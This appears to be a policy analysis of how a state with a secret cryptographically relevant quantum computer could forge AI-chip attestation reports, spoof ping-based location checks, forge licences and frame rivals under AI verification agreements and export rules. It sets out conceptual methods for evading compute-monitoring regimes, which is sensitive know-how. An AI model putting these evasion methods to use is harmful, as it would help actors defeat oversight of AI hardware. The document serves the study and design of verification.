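# Secret quantum code-breaking by a state and trust in AI verification

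## Quantum code-breaking, digital signatures and chip attestation

A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) is a quantum computer large and reliable enough to break the public-key cryptography now in use. Suppose that two states, A and B, have agreed to limit how they use their AI chips. Every chip in each state's data centres regularly sends the other state a short report on its firmware and settings, signed with a key inside the chip that the owner's engineers cannot extract. A finds that the signatures on B's reports are valid and concludes that B is keeping to the agreement. But B secretly has a CRQC, which it can use to compute the private keys behind the signatures that A trusts and the private keys that A's government uses. B can run its chips in a forbidden configuration, write the reports that compliant chips would have sent, and sign them so that every check passes.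 It can also read much of what A sends over encrypted links.

The holder is a state in B's position, which has the machine. A relying state is one in A's position, which trusts signatures or encryption that the holder can break. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a CRQC, so the evidence about its consequences is indirect. It comes from protocol designs, declassified code-breaking records, forensic work on forged certificates, nuclear monitoring practice, the public record of quantum research and formal models of secrecy. Since December 2026, it also includes some cryptographic discoveries that AI companies have reported to the US government but not published.

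### Public keys and private keys

Two parties who use a symmetric cipher, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), must share a secret key before they start. Public-key cryptography removes that need by giving each party a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which only the owner has. The public key is easy to compute from the private key, but computing the private key from the public key is infeasible for an ordinary computer using any published method.

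In RSA, a system from 1977, the easy direction is multiplication. The owner picks two large primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N*, which has up to 617 decimal digits in the common RSA-2048 version (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). Anyone who could factor *N* into *p* and *q* could quickly compute the private key. Elliptic-curve systems use a different calculation. Everyone agrees on a curve, a starting point *G* on it, and a rule for adding points. The private key is a large number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG*, the sum of *d* copies of *G*. Recovering *d* from *Q* is the discrete logarithm problem.

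Key pairs have two relevant uses, the first of which is key exchange. In the Diffie–Hellman method, one party picks a secret number *a* and sends *aG*, while the other picks a secret number *b* and sends *bG*. Both can then compute *abG*, but an eavesdropper who saw both messages cannot. They use this shared point as the key for a symmetric cipher that encrypts their traffic.

The other job is the digital signature, a value that only the owner of a private key should be able to make and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve version, the signer first puts the message through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fixed-length number *h*. The signer then picks a fresh random number *k*, takes *r* as the horizontal coordinate of the point *kG*, and computes *s* = (*h* + *rd*)/*k*, with all arithmetic modulo the number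 of points that *G* generates. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Anyone can check it by computing (*h*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*. If the signer used the right *d*, this sum equals *kG*, so its horizontal coordinate is *r*. Nobody has published a practical way to find a valid *s* on an ordinary computer without *d*.

### What Shor's algorithm does

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could efficiently solve both factoring and the discrete logarithm (Recht 2026, *Cryptopocalypse*). In effect, his algorithm takes a public key and returns the private key.

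Shor's algorithm factors a number *N* by finding a period. It picks a number *a* that shares no factor with *N* and uses the remainders when *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on are divided by *N*. These remainders eventually repeat with some period *r*. For *N* = 15 and *a* = 7, they are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so *r* is 4. Raising *a* to half the period gives 7² = 49. The number below it, 48, shares the factor 3 with 15, and the number above it, 50, shares the factor 5. Some choices of *a* fail, and the algorithm then tries another. An ordinary computer can do all of this easily except find *r*, which can have hundreds of digits for a real key. A quantum computer can hold a superposition of a vast number of exponents and compute all the remainders in one pass. Measuring that state directly would give one random remainder, which is useless. Shor's algorithm therefore applies a Fourier transform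 first, which makes the outcomes unrelated to the period mostly cancel, so that the measurement gives a number from which *r* can be calculated.

The attack on elliptic curves works similarly. It uses the function *uG* + *vQ* of two numbers *u* and *v*. Because *Q* is *dG*, the result does not change when *u* falls by *d* and *v* rises by 1. This repetition is also a period, and finding it gives *d*. The work grows only as a polynomial in the length of the key, so moderately longer keys would not restore security.

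Hash functions and symmetric ciphers have no public key to start from and no known periodic structure of this sort to exploit. The best general quantum attack on them is Grover's algorithm, which speeds up blind search so that it takes roughly the square root of the usual number of tries. Breaking a 256-bit AES key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps, far beyond any proposed machine. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2025) therefore treats the hashes in trusted-computing systems as weakened and the signatures as broken, and recommends hashes at least as strong as SHA-384. So the holder could not write forbidden firmware with the same hash as the approved version, but it would not need to, because it could put the approved hash into a false report and sign the report.

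### How a chip attests to its own state

Attestation is a signed report from a chip giving its identity and condition, such as its firmware or configuration. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes many of the relevant standards, describes the common pattern. A device has a built-in key pair, the vendor issues a certificate vouching for that key, and a verifier checks the device's signed claims against a policy. NVIDIA, the leading maker of data-centre AI chips, built its version for cloud customers who do not want to take the cloud operator's word about the machines they rent. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin platforms support the underlying feature, confidential computing.

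The process begins in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a different private identity key into fuses on each H100, a Hopper chip, according to its white paper on the H100. The company keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key. On Blackwell chips, software, firmware and the host computer never have access to the fused key, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

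When the chip starts up, it measures its firmware, which means hashing the code so that any change produces a different number. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an outside security study of NVIDIA's system, found that a report has room for 64 of these measurements, each recording the hash of one component. The chip also combines its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the identity key.

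The verifier now sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before, which NVIDIA requires to be at least 128 bits long. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements into a report, signs it with the attestation key and sends it back. Without the nonce, an operator could record a report while the chip was in order and replay it after changing the firmware.

A verifier needs to know whose key made a signature before it can put much trust in it, even if the signature is valid. It learns this from the certificate chain, the series of signatures that links a chip's key to the root key, which is the manufacturer's top signing key and the basis for trusting every chip's own key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* counts five certificates in NVIDIA's chain. From bottom to top, they are for the attestation key, the chip's identity key, the authority that provisions chips at manufacture, the chip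 model, and the root, whose certificate NVIDIA signs with the root key itself. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the one that the driver supplies, and checks with an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the root as the authority that "can be inherently trusted", though no higher authority can confirm that it deserves this trust.

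Finally, the verifier fetches a file of approved measurements for that firmware and driver version, checks NVIDIA's signature on the file (which has its own certificate chain), and compares the approved hashes with those in the report. If they match, the chip passes.

The H100 white paper gives the identity key as a 384-bit elliptic-curve key. NVIDIA's documentation for the GB200 NVL switch system, updated in March 2026, lists ECDSA on the P-384 curve, with SHA-384 as the hash, for each of the attesting parts. Those parts are on the switch tray that connects the GPUs, and they don't include the GPU itself. But NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the procedure for a Blackwell GPU as identical to the one for Hopper, so the GPU probably uses ECDSA on P-384 too. The exact variant hardly matters here, because Shor's algorithm applies to every signature scheme based on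 an ordinary elliptic curve.

### Attestation between states

A verification regime is the set of rules, devices and inspections by which parties check that an agreement or licence is kept. The prover is the party being checked, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Under a mutual agreement, each state is the prover for its own chips and the verifier for the other's. Under an export licence, the buyer is the prover and the exporting state is the verifier. Attestation is attractive because a verifier could use it to check a very large number of chips from abroad without inspecting them on site.

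The arrangement depends on the prover being unable to get at the keys inside the chips, even though it owns the chips, the building and the power supply. Commercial attestation makes a fairly modest version of this assumption. NVIDIA's H100 white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats the design covers, and a state with a good laboratory might extract a key from a chip without a quantum computer. A state with a CRQC would not have to open a chip, because it could compute the private keys from the public keys in the certificates that the system gives every verifier. It could also compute the root private key, which no laboratory could extract from the chips NVIDIA sells because it is not stored in them.

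### Reading and forging

A CRQC would give its holder two powers. The first is reading a rival's secrets. The holder records an encrypted session, takes *aG* from the opening exchange, computes *a*, and uses it to derive the session key. An H100 sets up its encrypted link to the host computer with a Diffie–Hellman exchange of this kind, followed by 256-bit AES. The holder doesn't have to attack the AES or send anything to the rival, whose systems keep working as before. The method also works on recordings that are years old.

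The holder forges evidence by computing a signing key, using it to sign a report that no chip produced, and giving that report to someone else. A genuine signer produces an ECDSA signature by picking a random *k* and applying the signing formula with the key *d*. The holder has the same *d* and can follow the same steps, so the possible signatures and their probabilities are the same, and no test of the signature can distinguish a forged signature from a genuine one. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the list of results its verifier returns, covers the nonce, the signature, the certificate chain, revocation and the match with approved measurements. A carefully composed forged report would pass all of these checks, because none of them tests where the report was signed.

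Reading messages and forging signatures also take different amounts of quantum computing. Modern protocols use fresh secrets for each session, so reading takes roughly one run of the quantum computer per session. A signing key stays in use for much longer, and one run lets the holder forge as many signatures as it wants until someone replaces the key. But other evidence can contradict a forgery. An inspector may find that a chip was switched off when it supposedly signed a report, or two reports from different places may carry the same chip's identity. When the holder only reads messages, it risks exposure mostly by acting on something it had no other way of knowing.

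The remedies also differ. Post-quantum cryptography uses public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and are meant to resist quantum attack. A relying state that adopts it protects its future messages but not those a rival has already recorded. Forged reports stop working once verifiers no longer accept the old signatures. If a chip has an elliptic-curve key burned into its fuses, rejecting those signatures could mean giving up attestation from that chip altogether.

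### The position in December 2026

No publicly known machine can do any of this. Recht, a sceptic, says quantum engineers have never factored a number larger than 15, and he is not frightened by the prospect that they will. Other researchers take the prospect seriously enough to estimate running times. The study that Farkas reported in November 2026 suggests that breaking RSA-2048 would take about three days. Neither the sceptics nor these researchers can rule out an unannounced machine.

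Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and they named quantum computing as a separate concern. The NSA nonetheless urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reproduces a post in which Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. The details remain secret. If the discoveries provide a practical way to compute private keys on ordinary hardware, whoever has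 the method could forge attestation reports as the holder of a CRQC could, but without having to hide a quantum computer.

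## How far AI agreements and export licences depend on attestation

A forged attestation report does harm only where someone relies on attestation, and in December 2026 few arrangements rely on it. NVIDIA runs a service that uses signed reports to help customers through US export audits. The main export rules depend mostly on who is buying the chips and where they are going. Congress may soon pass a law letting the government demand location checks that depend on signatures. Schemes for rival states to check each other's AI data centres are still proposals.

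### What NVIDIA has deployed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls on AI chips. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. NVIDIA had first presented the tool as an opt-in service for monitoring power use and faults. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the policy is a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

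Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small share of all such GPUs, since NVIDIA's own cloud service alone runs hundreds of thousands. According to NVIDIA's technical introduction, a software agent on the host computer collects a signed attestation report from each GPU and sends it to an NVIDIA service, which returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, and the customer can download the results as a report.

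The agent also sends figures for temperature, power and errors. These come from open-source software on a machine that the customer controls, so a dishonest customer could probably change them. To change the GPU's signed measurements, the customer would have to forge the signature.

The service has two gaps that matter for export control. It offers attestation for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for the older Hopper generation. The technical introduction also gives no method for measuring a GPU's location, although NVIDIA advertises the tool as a way to verify it. The introduction mentions only "compute zones", which include groups of machines that the customer has enrolled at the same site, so the location evidence may rest partly on the customer's own records. NVIDIA staff also check customer sites after shipment, and a forged signature would not affect what they find.

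Other chip makers may have similar tools for internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a Reuters report, citing two sources, that Alphabet tracks its in-house AI chips across its data centres. Alphabet does this to protect its property, so no other state relies on the results.

### What export law requires

Two BIS rules from 2026 set much of the current law. The January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed how the bureau reviews applications to sell NVIDIA's H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau. BIS used to presume it would refuse these applications, and now it decides case by case. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the conditions, which include certification that US supply is sufficient, third-party testing in the US, and safeguards on who the customers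 are and who can use the chips remotely. The H200 is a Hopper chip, so Fleet Intelligence could not currently attest it even if BIS required it.

The November rule deals with companies that use restricted chips over the internet instead of buying them. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop firms from getting round the shipping restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered buyers.

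Attestation could do little to enforce the remote-access part of this rule, because a chip's signed statement about its firmware does not show who owns the company renting the chip. BIS has to learn that from contracts, customer records and investigations, so forging a chip's signature would not help much in evading the rule.

### What the Chip Security Act would add

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry, or be subject to, some mechanism for detecting diversion to forbidden destinations. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By July, its supporters expected it to go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the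 first time (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law, though its wording could still change.

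The Chip Security Act would not necessarily make anyone depend on signatures. The March 2026 text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), accepts any one of about four kinds of mechanism, and the Commerce Department chooses which. One is a periodic audit or inventory at the approved destination. In the July 2025 text, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), the others were a US company's certification that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, the chips' responses to "pings" from a trusted server at a known place, and any other method the department approved for establishing location with significant confidence. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) refers to "company attestations" as one of the options. These appear to be statements by a firm rather than attestation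 by a chip.

Of these options, only the ping plainly needs a signature from the chip. The industry has given mixed accounts of whether it would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who cosponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Newsroom America reports that the company did not respond to requests to confirm it. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of the necessary technology, and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

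Under the March text, the Commerce Department would have to impose a requirement within a year, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". A ping system built on those terms would almost certainly use the signing keys already in the chips, which a CRQC could break.

On-site audits would avoid this dependence, but Rehman points out that the text asks for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive.

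### How a location check works

A ping-based check combines a signature with a timing measurement. The verifier, or someone it trusts, runs a "landmark" server at a known place. The server sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and returns the signature. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes a time *t*, the device that replied must be within a distance *d* ≤ *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light, or about 150 kilometres for each millisecond. A reply after 4 milliseconds must have come from within 600 kilometres. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai could not reply to a Singapore server in less than about 25 milliseconds.

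Real replies are slower than this because light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours, and routers add delays. These effects can only make a chip look further away than it is, so a congested network might cause an honest operator to fail the check but could not help a distant chip to pass. The method is good enough for the purpose Tom's Hardware describes, which is to find roughly what country a chip is in.

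The chip's signing time is harder to allow for. If signing takes 10 milliseconds and the server ignores it, a chip in the next room could appear to be up to 1,500 kilometres away. If the server subtracts an allowance *p*, the limit becomes *d* ≤ *c*(*t* − *p*)/2, which is tighter but assumes that nobody can sign faster than the chip. Someone who had the chip's private key could sign on a faster computer and be up to 150 kilometres beyond the limit for every millisecond saved.

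The delay shows only that something nearby responded, so the signature is needed to identify the chip. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes this part of Foster's idea as using "cryptographic challenges" to verify that chips are present.

Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Singapore to Shanghai and leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore to respond in its place. As long as the signature is secure, the computer has to forward each nonce to Shanghai and wait for the signed reply, which adds a detectable delay. If a CRQC has recovered the chip's private key, the computer can sign the nonce itself. The speed-of-light limit still holds, so the server correctly measures the distance to the computer, but that measurement no longer reveals anything about the chip's location.

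### Proposals for agreements between states

Some researchers want chips to do much more than report their location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four mechanisms, including location checks. It draws on an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

Another is a usage record, in which the hardware would report how much computation a training run used, or something about the data and techniques, without revealing the model. A government could then check that training runs stayed within a size limit without learning the developer's trade secrets. The record is useful only if the developer cannot rewrite it, and a signature is the obvious protection.

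O'Gara and colleagues also consider limits on how many chips can work together. Training a leading model takes many chips with very fast links between them, so a verifier would like to know which chips are connected. Encrypted links could help prove this and could also cap the size of the group. Chips under such a cap need a way to recognise which others they may connect to. If they do this by checking certificates, someone who can forge certificates can add more chips to the group.

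The fourth mechanism is an offline licence, which the chip needs in order to work. In a natural design, a licensing authority signs a file that permits a certain amount of use, and the chip checks the signature with a public key stored inside it. When the allowance runs out, the owner has to ask for another licence. A state with a CRQC would attack the authority's signing key. With that key, the state could indefinitely license every chip that relies on it. Foster's original plan in 2025 had a similar element. He told Reuters he wanted rules to stop chips from booting up without a proper export licence.

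*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses which of the agreements that states might want could be verified. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common goal. They think the same of agreements to share chips or knowledge, provided that the sender accepts the risk of misuse. They rate rules about what happens inside data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

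Under their scheme for data centres, states would install special-purpose verification hardware in the centres that the agreement covers. They would also build a mutually verified data centre, whose hardware and code both sides have checked, for privacy-preserving computations. In outline, a state could submit sensitive material to this centre, and the other state would learn only whether the material complied with the rules. Neither would have to trust a computer that the other had built and controlled alone.

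Harack and colleagues deliberately make the problem harder with four pessimistic assumptions: AI training may spread across many small sites, algorithms may improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. The four do not include a rival that can break the cryptography. Part of their case for optimism is that verification already works across the internet "thanks to the remarkable abilities of modern cryptography". They do accept that every tool is imperfect and that states will often need to combine several.

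O'Gara and colleagues consider very capable attackers, possibly including states, and call for strong protection against tampering. That protection would not stop an attacker with a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), who would not need physical access to the chip.

The table's verdict on each scheme is inferred from what the scheme uses signatures for. The verdicts assume that the prover can forge any signature in use today, and they leave out evidence from outside the scheme that might expose the forgery.

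| Scheme | What the signature does | If the prover can forge signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Location ping | Shows which chip answered | Fails. The delay still shows that some device is nearby. |
| Usage record | Ties the record to a chip and protects it from editing | Fails |
| Limit on linked chips | Lets chips recognise permitted partners | Weakens. Limits on cables and switches still hold. |
| Expiring licence | Shows that the authority issued the licence | Fails. The prover can issue its own. |
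| Mutually verified data centre | Authenticates data that arrives from other sites | Weakens. The centre works correctly but may receive false data. |
| On-site audit | Nothing essential | Survives |
| Company's certification | Nothing, if people vouch for it on paper | Survives, but is only as good as the company's word |

The conclusion about the mutually verified data centre is the least certain, because it depends on how the data get there. If inspectors from both sides carry storage devices between sites, signatures matter little. If the prover's machines send signed records over a network, forged signatures could lead the centre to check invented records, even if the check itself is perfect. A state that sends secrets to the centre over a network also needs to be sure that the other side cannot break the encryption and read them.

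### How exposed the arrangements are

Present arrangements are not very vulnerable to forgery. A state that wants restricted chips has easier ways to get them than using a quantum computer to deceive Fleet Intelligence. Faisal reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China. Most data-centre GPUs are probably outside the service, and a state that gave forged reports to smugglers would increase the risk of exposing its code-breaking ability, which is worth far more than a few shipments.

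The new requirement for foreign neoclouds, which rent out chips, will increase the exposure somewhat, because these companies are a plausible route for diversion and BIS auditors may come to trust a clean report from the tool. How much this matters depends on whether the auditors keep visiting sites. If the Chip Security Act passes and the Commerce Department chooses pings, many more chips will come under checks of this kind, and BIS will be tempted to save money on visits.

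US policy towards China itself does not yet depend on attestation in a comparable way. After returning from Asia with President Trump in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The US imposes these restrictions by itself. They work mainly by keeping chips away from China and do not require the US to believe signed reports from Chinese data centres.

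An agreement between states would be much more exposed, because the verifier would rely on signed reports from buildings it could seldom enter, and might have made concessions in return. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators who can reliably monitor how chips are used may have less need to keep them out of rivals' hands, though they think the confidence required might be extremely high. If a government relaxed its export controls on that basis and the buyer secretly had a CRQC, the buyer would already own the chips by the time anyone discovered the reports were false.

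## What a secret quantum computer could forge and read

What a state could do with a secret CRQC depends on whether it is the prover, the verifier or an outsider to the verification regime.

### The holder certifies its own compliance

Suppose B is the holder and wants to train a model that its agreement with A forbids. A sends a fresh nonce to each of B's chips to stop B from replaying old reports, but the nonce has to pass through B's network. B can divert it to an ordinary server, which puts it into a new, forged report and signs the result.

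This is the easiest position for a forger, because B controls the route as well as the key. The reports come from B's data centres, as A expects.

More elaborate schemes have the same weakness. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe workload certificates, which are signed statements in which chips confirm, for example, that particular code and data produced a particular model. B might try to hide a forbidden training run by withholding its certificate. As one remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a count of the certificates it has produced and send the verifier the total in a signed message. If a chip reported 813 certificates and B had handed over 812, A would know that one was missing. But B could forge the chip's signature on a message that gives the total as 812.

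Inventing a training run would be harder than hiding one. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier re-run random segments of a declared run on trusted chips and check whether the results roughly match. They accept that a prover might fake results it never computed, and that catching this would take further tests. B would probably do better to do a real, permitted run on some of its chips and use forged reports to hide what the others were doing.

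### The holder checks someone else

Now suppose A has the secret quantum computer and supervises B's chips. The agreement may entitle A to very little information, perhaps only whether each of B's training runs passed a test. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting a test's result to a few bits so that it reveals little. But if B sends the underlying logs to the test site over an encrypted link that A can record, A can read the logs, and the limit on the result no longer protects B's secrets. Links that never leave B's buildings are much safer, since A would first have to get a tap inside.

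A could also forge evidence of a violation by B. It would compute the private key of one of B's chips and use it to sign a report showing forbidden firmware, with a nonce that A chose. A could accuse B without this forgery, which would serve only to persuade others, such as allies deciding whether to join in sanctions.

*AMORT-V1* (2026), a proposed attestation scheme for industrial controllers, shows why the signature should not persuade outsiders. It authenticates individual reports with a message authentication code, a tag computed from a secret key that the device and the verifier share. This tag does not prove which device produced a report, because the verifier has the same key and could have written the report itself. The scheme therefore also uses signatures. But if A has a CRQC, it could forge an elliptic-curve signature from B's chip, so the signature is no better proof to outsiders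 than a shared-key code.

The outsiders would not know this. B would know that the report was false, but could explain it only by claiming that A had stolen a key or broken the signature scheme, and a guilty state might claim the same. B could invite inspectors, but an inspection in June is weak evidence about what a chip was running in March.

### A third state frames one party to the other

A third state, C, can sign a report with the key of one of B's chips but cannot easily get A to accept it as B's answer. A chooses the nonce and expects a reply over an established connection. To answer in B's place, C would need to control part of that connection and stop the genuine reply from arriving. Even then, A would probably first ask B about the result.

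Faking a leak would be simpler. C could forge a workload certificate for a banned training run and pass it to A as a stolen document, through an agent or a journalist. A would find the signature valid. B would deny the run and could offer a signed count from the chip showing that it had issued no extra certificate, but A might conclude that B had tampered with the counter. Neither would have much reason to suspect C, which might want the agreement to collapse or want A to stop selling chips to B.

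C can also choose which signature to forge, because many users never check a chip's report themselves. In Intel's attestation service, for example, NVIDIA's remote verifier checks the GPU's evidence and returns a signed token with its verdict. Intel's service then checks the token's certificate and includes the token in its own signed result. Anyone who could forge that token would not need a report from the chip.

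Framing is risky for C because it cannot control how A and B respond. If they compared records and ruled out a stolen key, broken cryptography would be one of the few explanations left.

### How many keys the holder needs

If a quantum computer took ten minutes to compute each private key, it could compute 144 a day. Each chip has its own identity key, so computing the keys for a data centre with 10,000 chips would take about 69 days. Computing them for the 100,000 or more GPUs in NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service would take nearly two years.

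The holder can work much faster by breaking a single key higher up the certificate chain, which takes ten minutes. An ordinary computer can then generate a new key pair for each of the 10,000 chips and use the higher key to sign certificates presenting the new keys as the chips' own. In NVIDIA's chain, any of the three keys above the chip's own would be enough for one data centre of identical chips. The root key is the most useful key to break because it covers every model and cannot be replaced quietly. If NVIDIA revoked a lower certificate, someone with the root key could sign a substitute. Replacing the root key means changing the copy that every verifier has stored.

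Ten minutes is in line with recent estimates for 256-bit elliptic-curve keys. In a Google-led paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) count Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that largely determine the running time. They assume each gate takes about 15 microseconds on superconducting hardware. Their two circuits, with 70 million and 90 million gates, would take about 18 and 23 minutes on fewer than half a million physical qubits. Half of the work depends only on the curve, so a machine could do it before receiving the key to attack. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites a more recent estimate of 40 million gates, which would take about ten minutes at the same speed.

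Those estimates are for Bitcoin's 256-bit curve, but the chips use longer keys, such as the 384-bit identity key in NVIDIA's H100. The Google team withheld its circuits, but *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gives comparable ones, including a version for any prime field that needs about 84 million gates at 256 bits. The number of gates needed to add two points grows with the square of the key length, and the number of additions grows in proportion to the length, so the total grows roughly with the cube. By extrapolation from the published counts, a 384-bit key would need about (384/256)³ ≈ 3.4 times as many gates, or some 285 million, which would take about 70 minutes. The machine would also need about 50% more logical (error-corrected) qubits.

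Other types of hardware would be far slower. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses machines that use neutral atoms as qubits. These would need only tens of thousands of physical qubits, but the fastest design would take about ten days to break a 256-bit key.

| Key and machine | One key | 10,000 keys |
|---|---|---|
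| Worked example | 10 minutes | 69 days |
| 256-bit curve, superconducting (Babbush and colleagues) | 18 minutes | 4 months |
| 384-bit curve, superconducting (extrapolated) | 70 minutes | 16 months |
| 256-bit curve, neutral atoms (Cain and colleagues) | 10 days | 270 years |
| 384-bit curve, neutral atoms (extrapolated) | 34 days | 930 years |

The exact figures deserve little weight because, as *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) warns, published estimates rest on different cost models. But the ratio between the figures for one key and for 10,000 is the same in every row. On a slow machine, only the higher keys are practical targets, and waiting a month to break one would hardly matter because such keys stay in use for so long.

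Computing keys in bulk can take less work per key. Babbush and colleagues describe an earlier design by Daniel Litinski that needs about 200 million gates for a single key but only 50 million per key when it attacks several together. A fourfold reduction would cut the 69 days to about 17, although part of Litinski's reduction requires a much larger machine.

Some chip makers use RSA for the keys higher in their certificate chains, which changes what a quantum computer would need to break them. An H100 in confidential mode needs a compatible host processor, and AMD makes one family of these. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) lists a 4096-bit RSA root key and a 4096-bit RSA intermediate key for each product, both with certificates valid for 25 years. The processors themselves sign with 384-bit elliptic-curve keys.

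Published estimates usually cover 2048-bit RSA. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) reduced the estimated requirement from 20 million physical qubits to 1 million, and Cain and colleagues put the running time for a machine of that size at a week. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives 3.14 days on 22,593 qubits that naturally suppress one type of error. An AMD root key is twice as long, which makes the work take roughly eight times as long, so Gidney's kind of machine might need eight weeks and more qubits. In that time, the holder of a quantum computer could compute about 1,150 individual chip keys at 70 minutes each. For a small data centre, computing the chip keys would therefore be quicker than computing the root key.

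A could detect false certificates made with a higher key if it had recorded the public identity key of every chip when B installed it, because a certificate for a newly invented key would not match A's list. This check would not catch stolen chip keys. NVIDIA could make the same comparison because it keeps the public half of each identity key, but AMD's service creates certificates on request and does not store them. Against a verifier with a complete list, B would have to compute the chips' real keys, which would take 69 days in the example, a delay that a patient state might accept.

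Firmware and licence files depend on signatures too. An H100 runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so with the firmware signing key B could install a version that ignores a limit built into the chip. B would then need forged reports to conceal the change. Exploiting licences would be simpler, since B could issue its own. Baker and colleagues suggest a licensing scheme in which chips slow down unless they regularly receive signed confirmation of compliance, so that any hidden data centre would soon become useless. With forged confirmations, B's hidden chips would keep running at full speed, and A would receive no request that might reveal them.

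### What the chip maker's government could do without the machine

NVIDIA has the root key, so it can certify a chip that does not exist without a quantum computer. The US government might be able to get false certificates by ordering the company to sign them. If so, a CRQC would add fairly little to what the US could forge on American chips. It would add much more for China, or any other state with no legal power over NVIDIA.

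A forgery's value also depends on who believes it, which widens the gap. China would have good reason to doubt a signature from an American chip in an American data centre. US officials have much less reason to doubt NVIDIA's signatures, so a foreign buyer who could forge them would be exploiting existing trust. Baker and colleagues discuss the problem of untrusted chip designers, particularly for a US-China agreement. They say such an agreement would need to stop a designer from abusing its usual authority to sign firmware updates.

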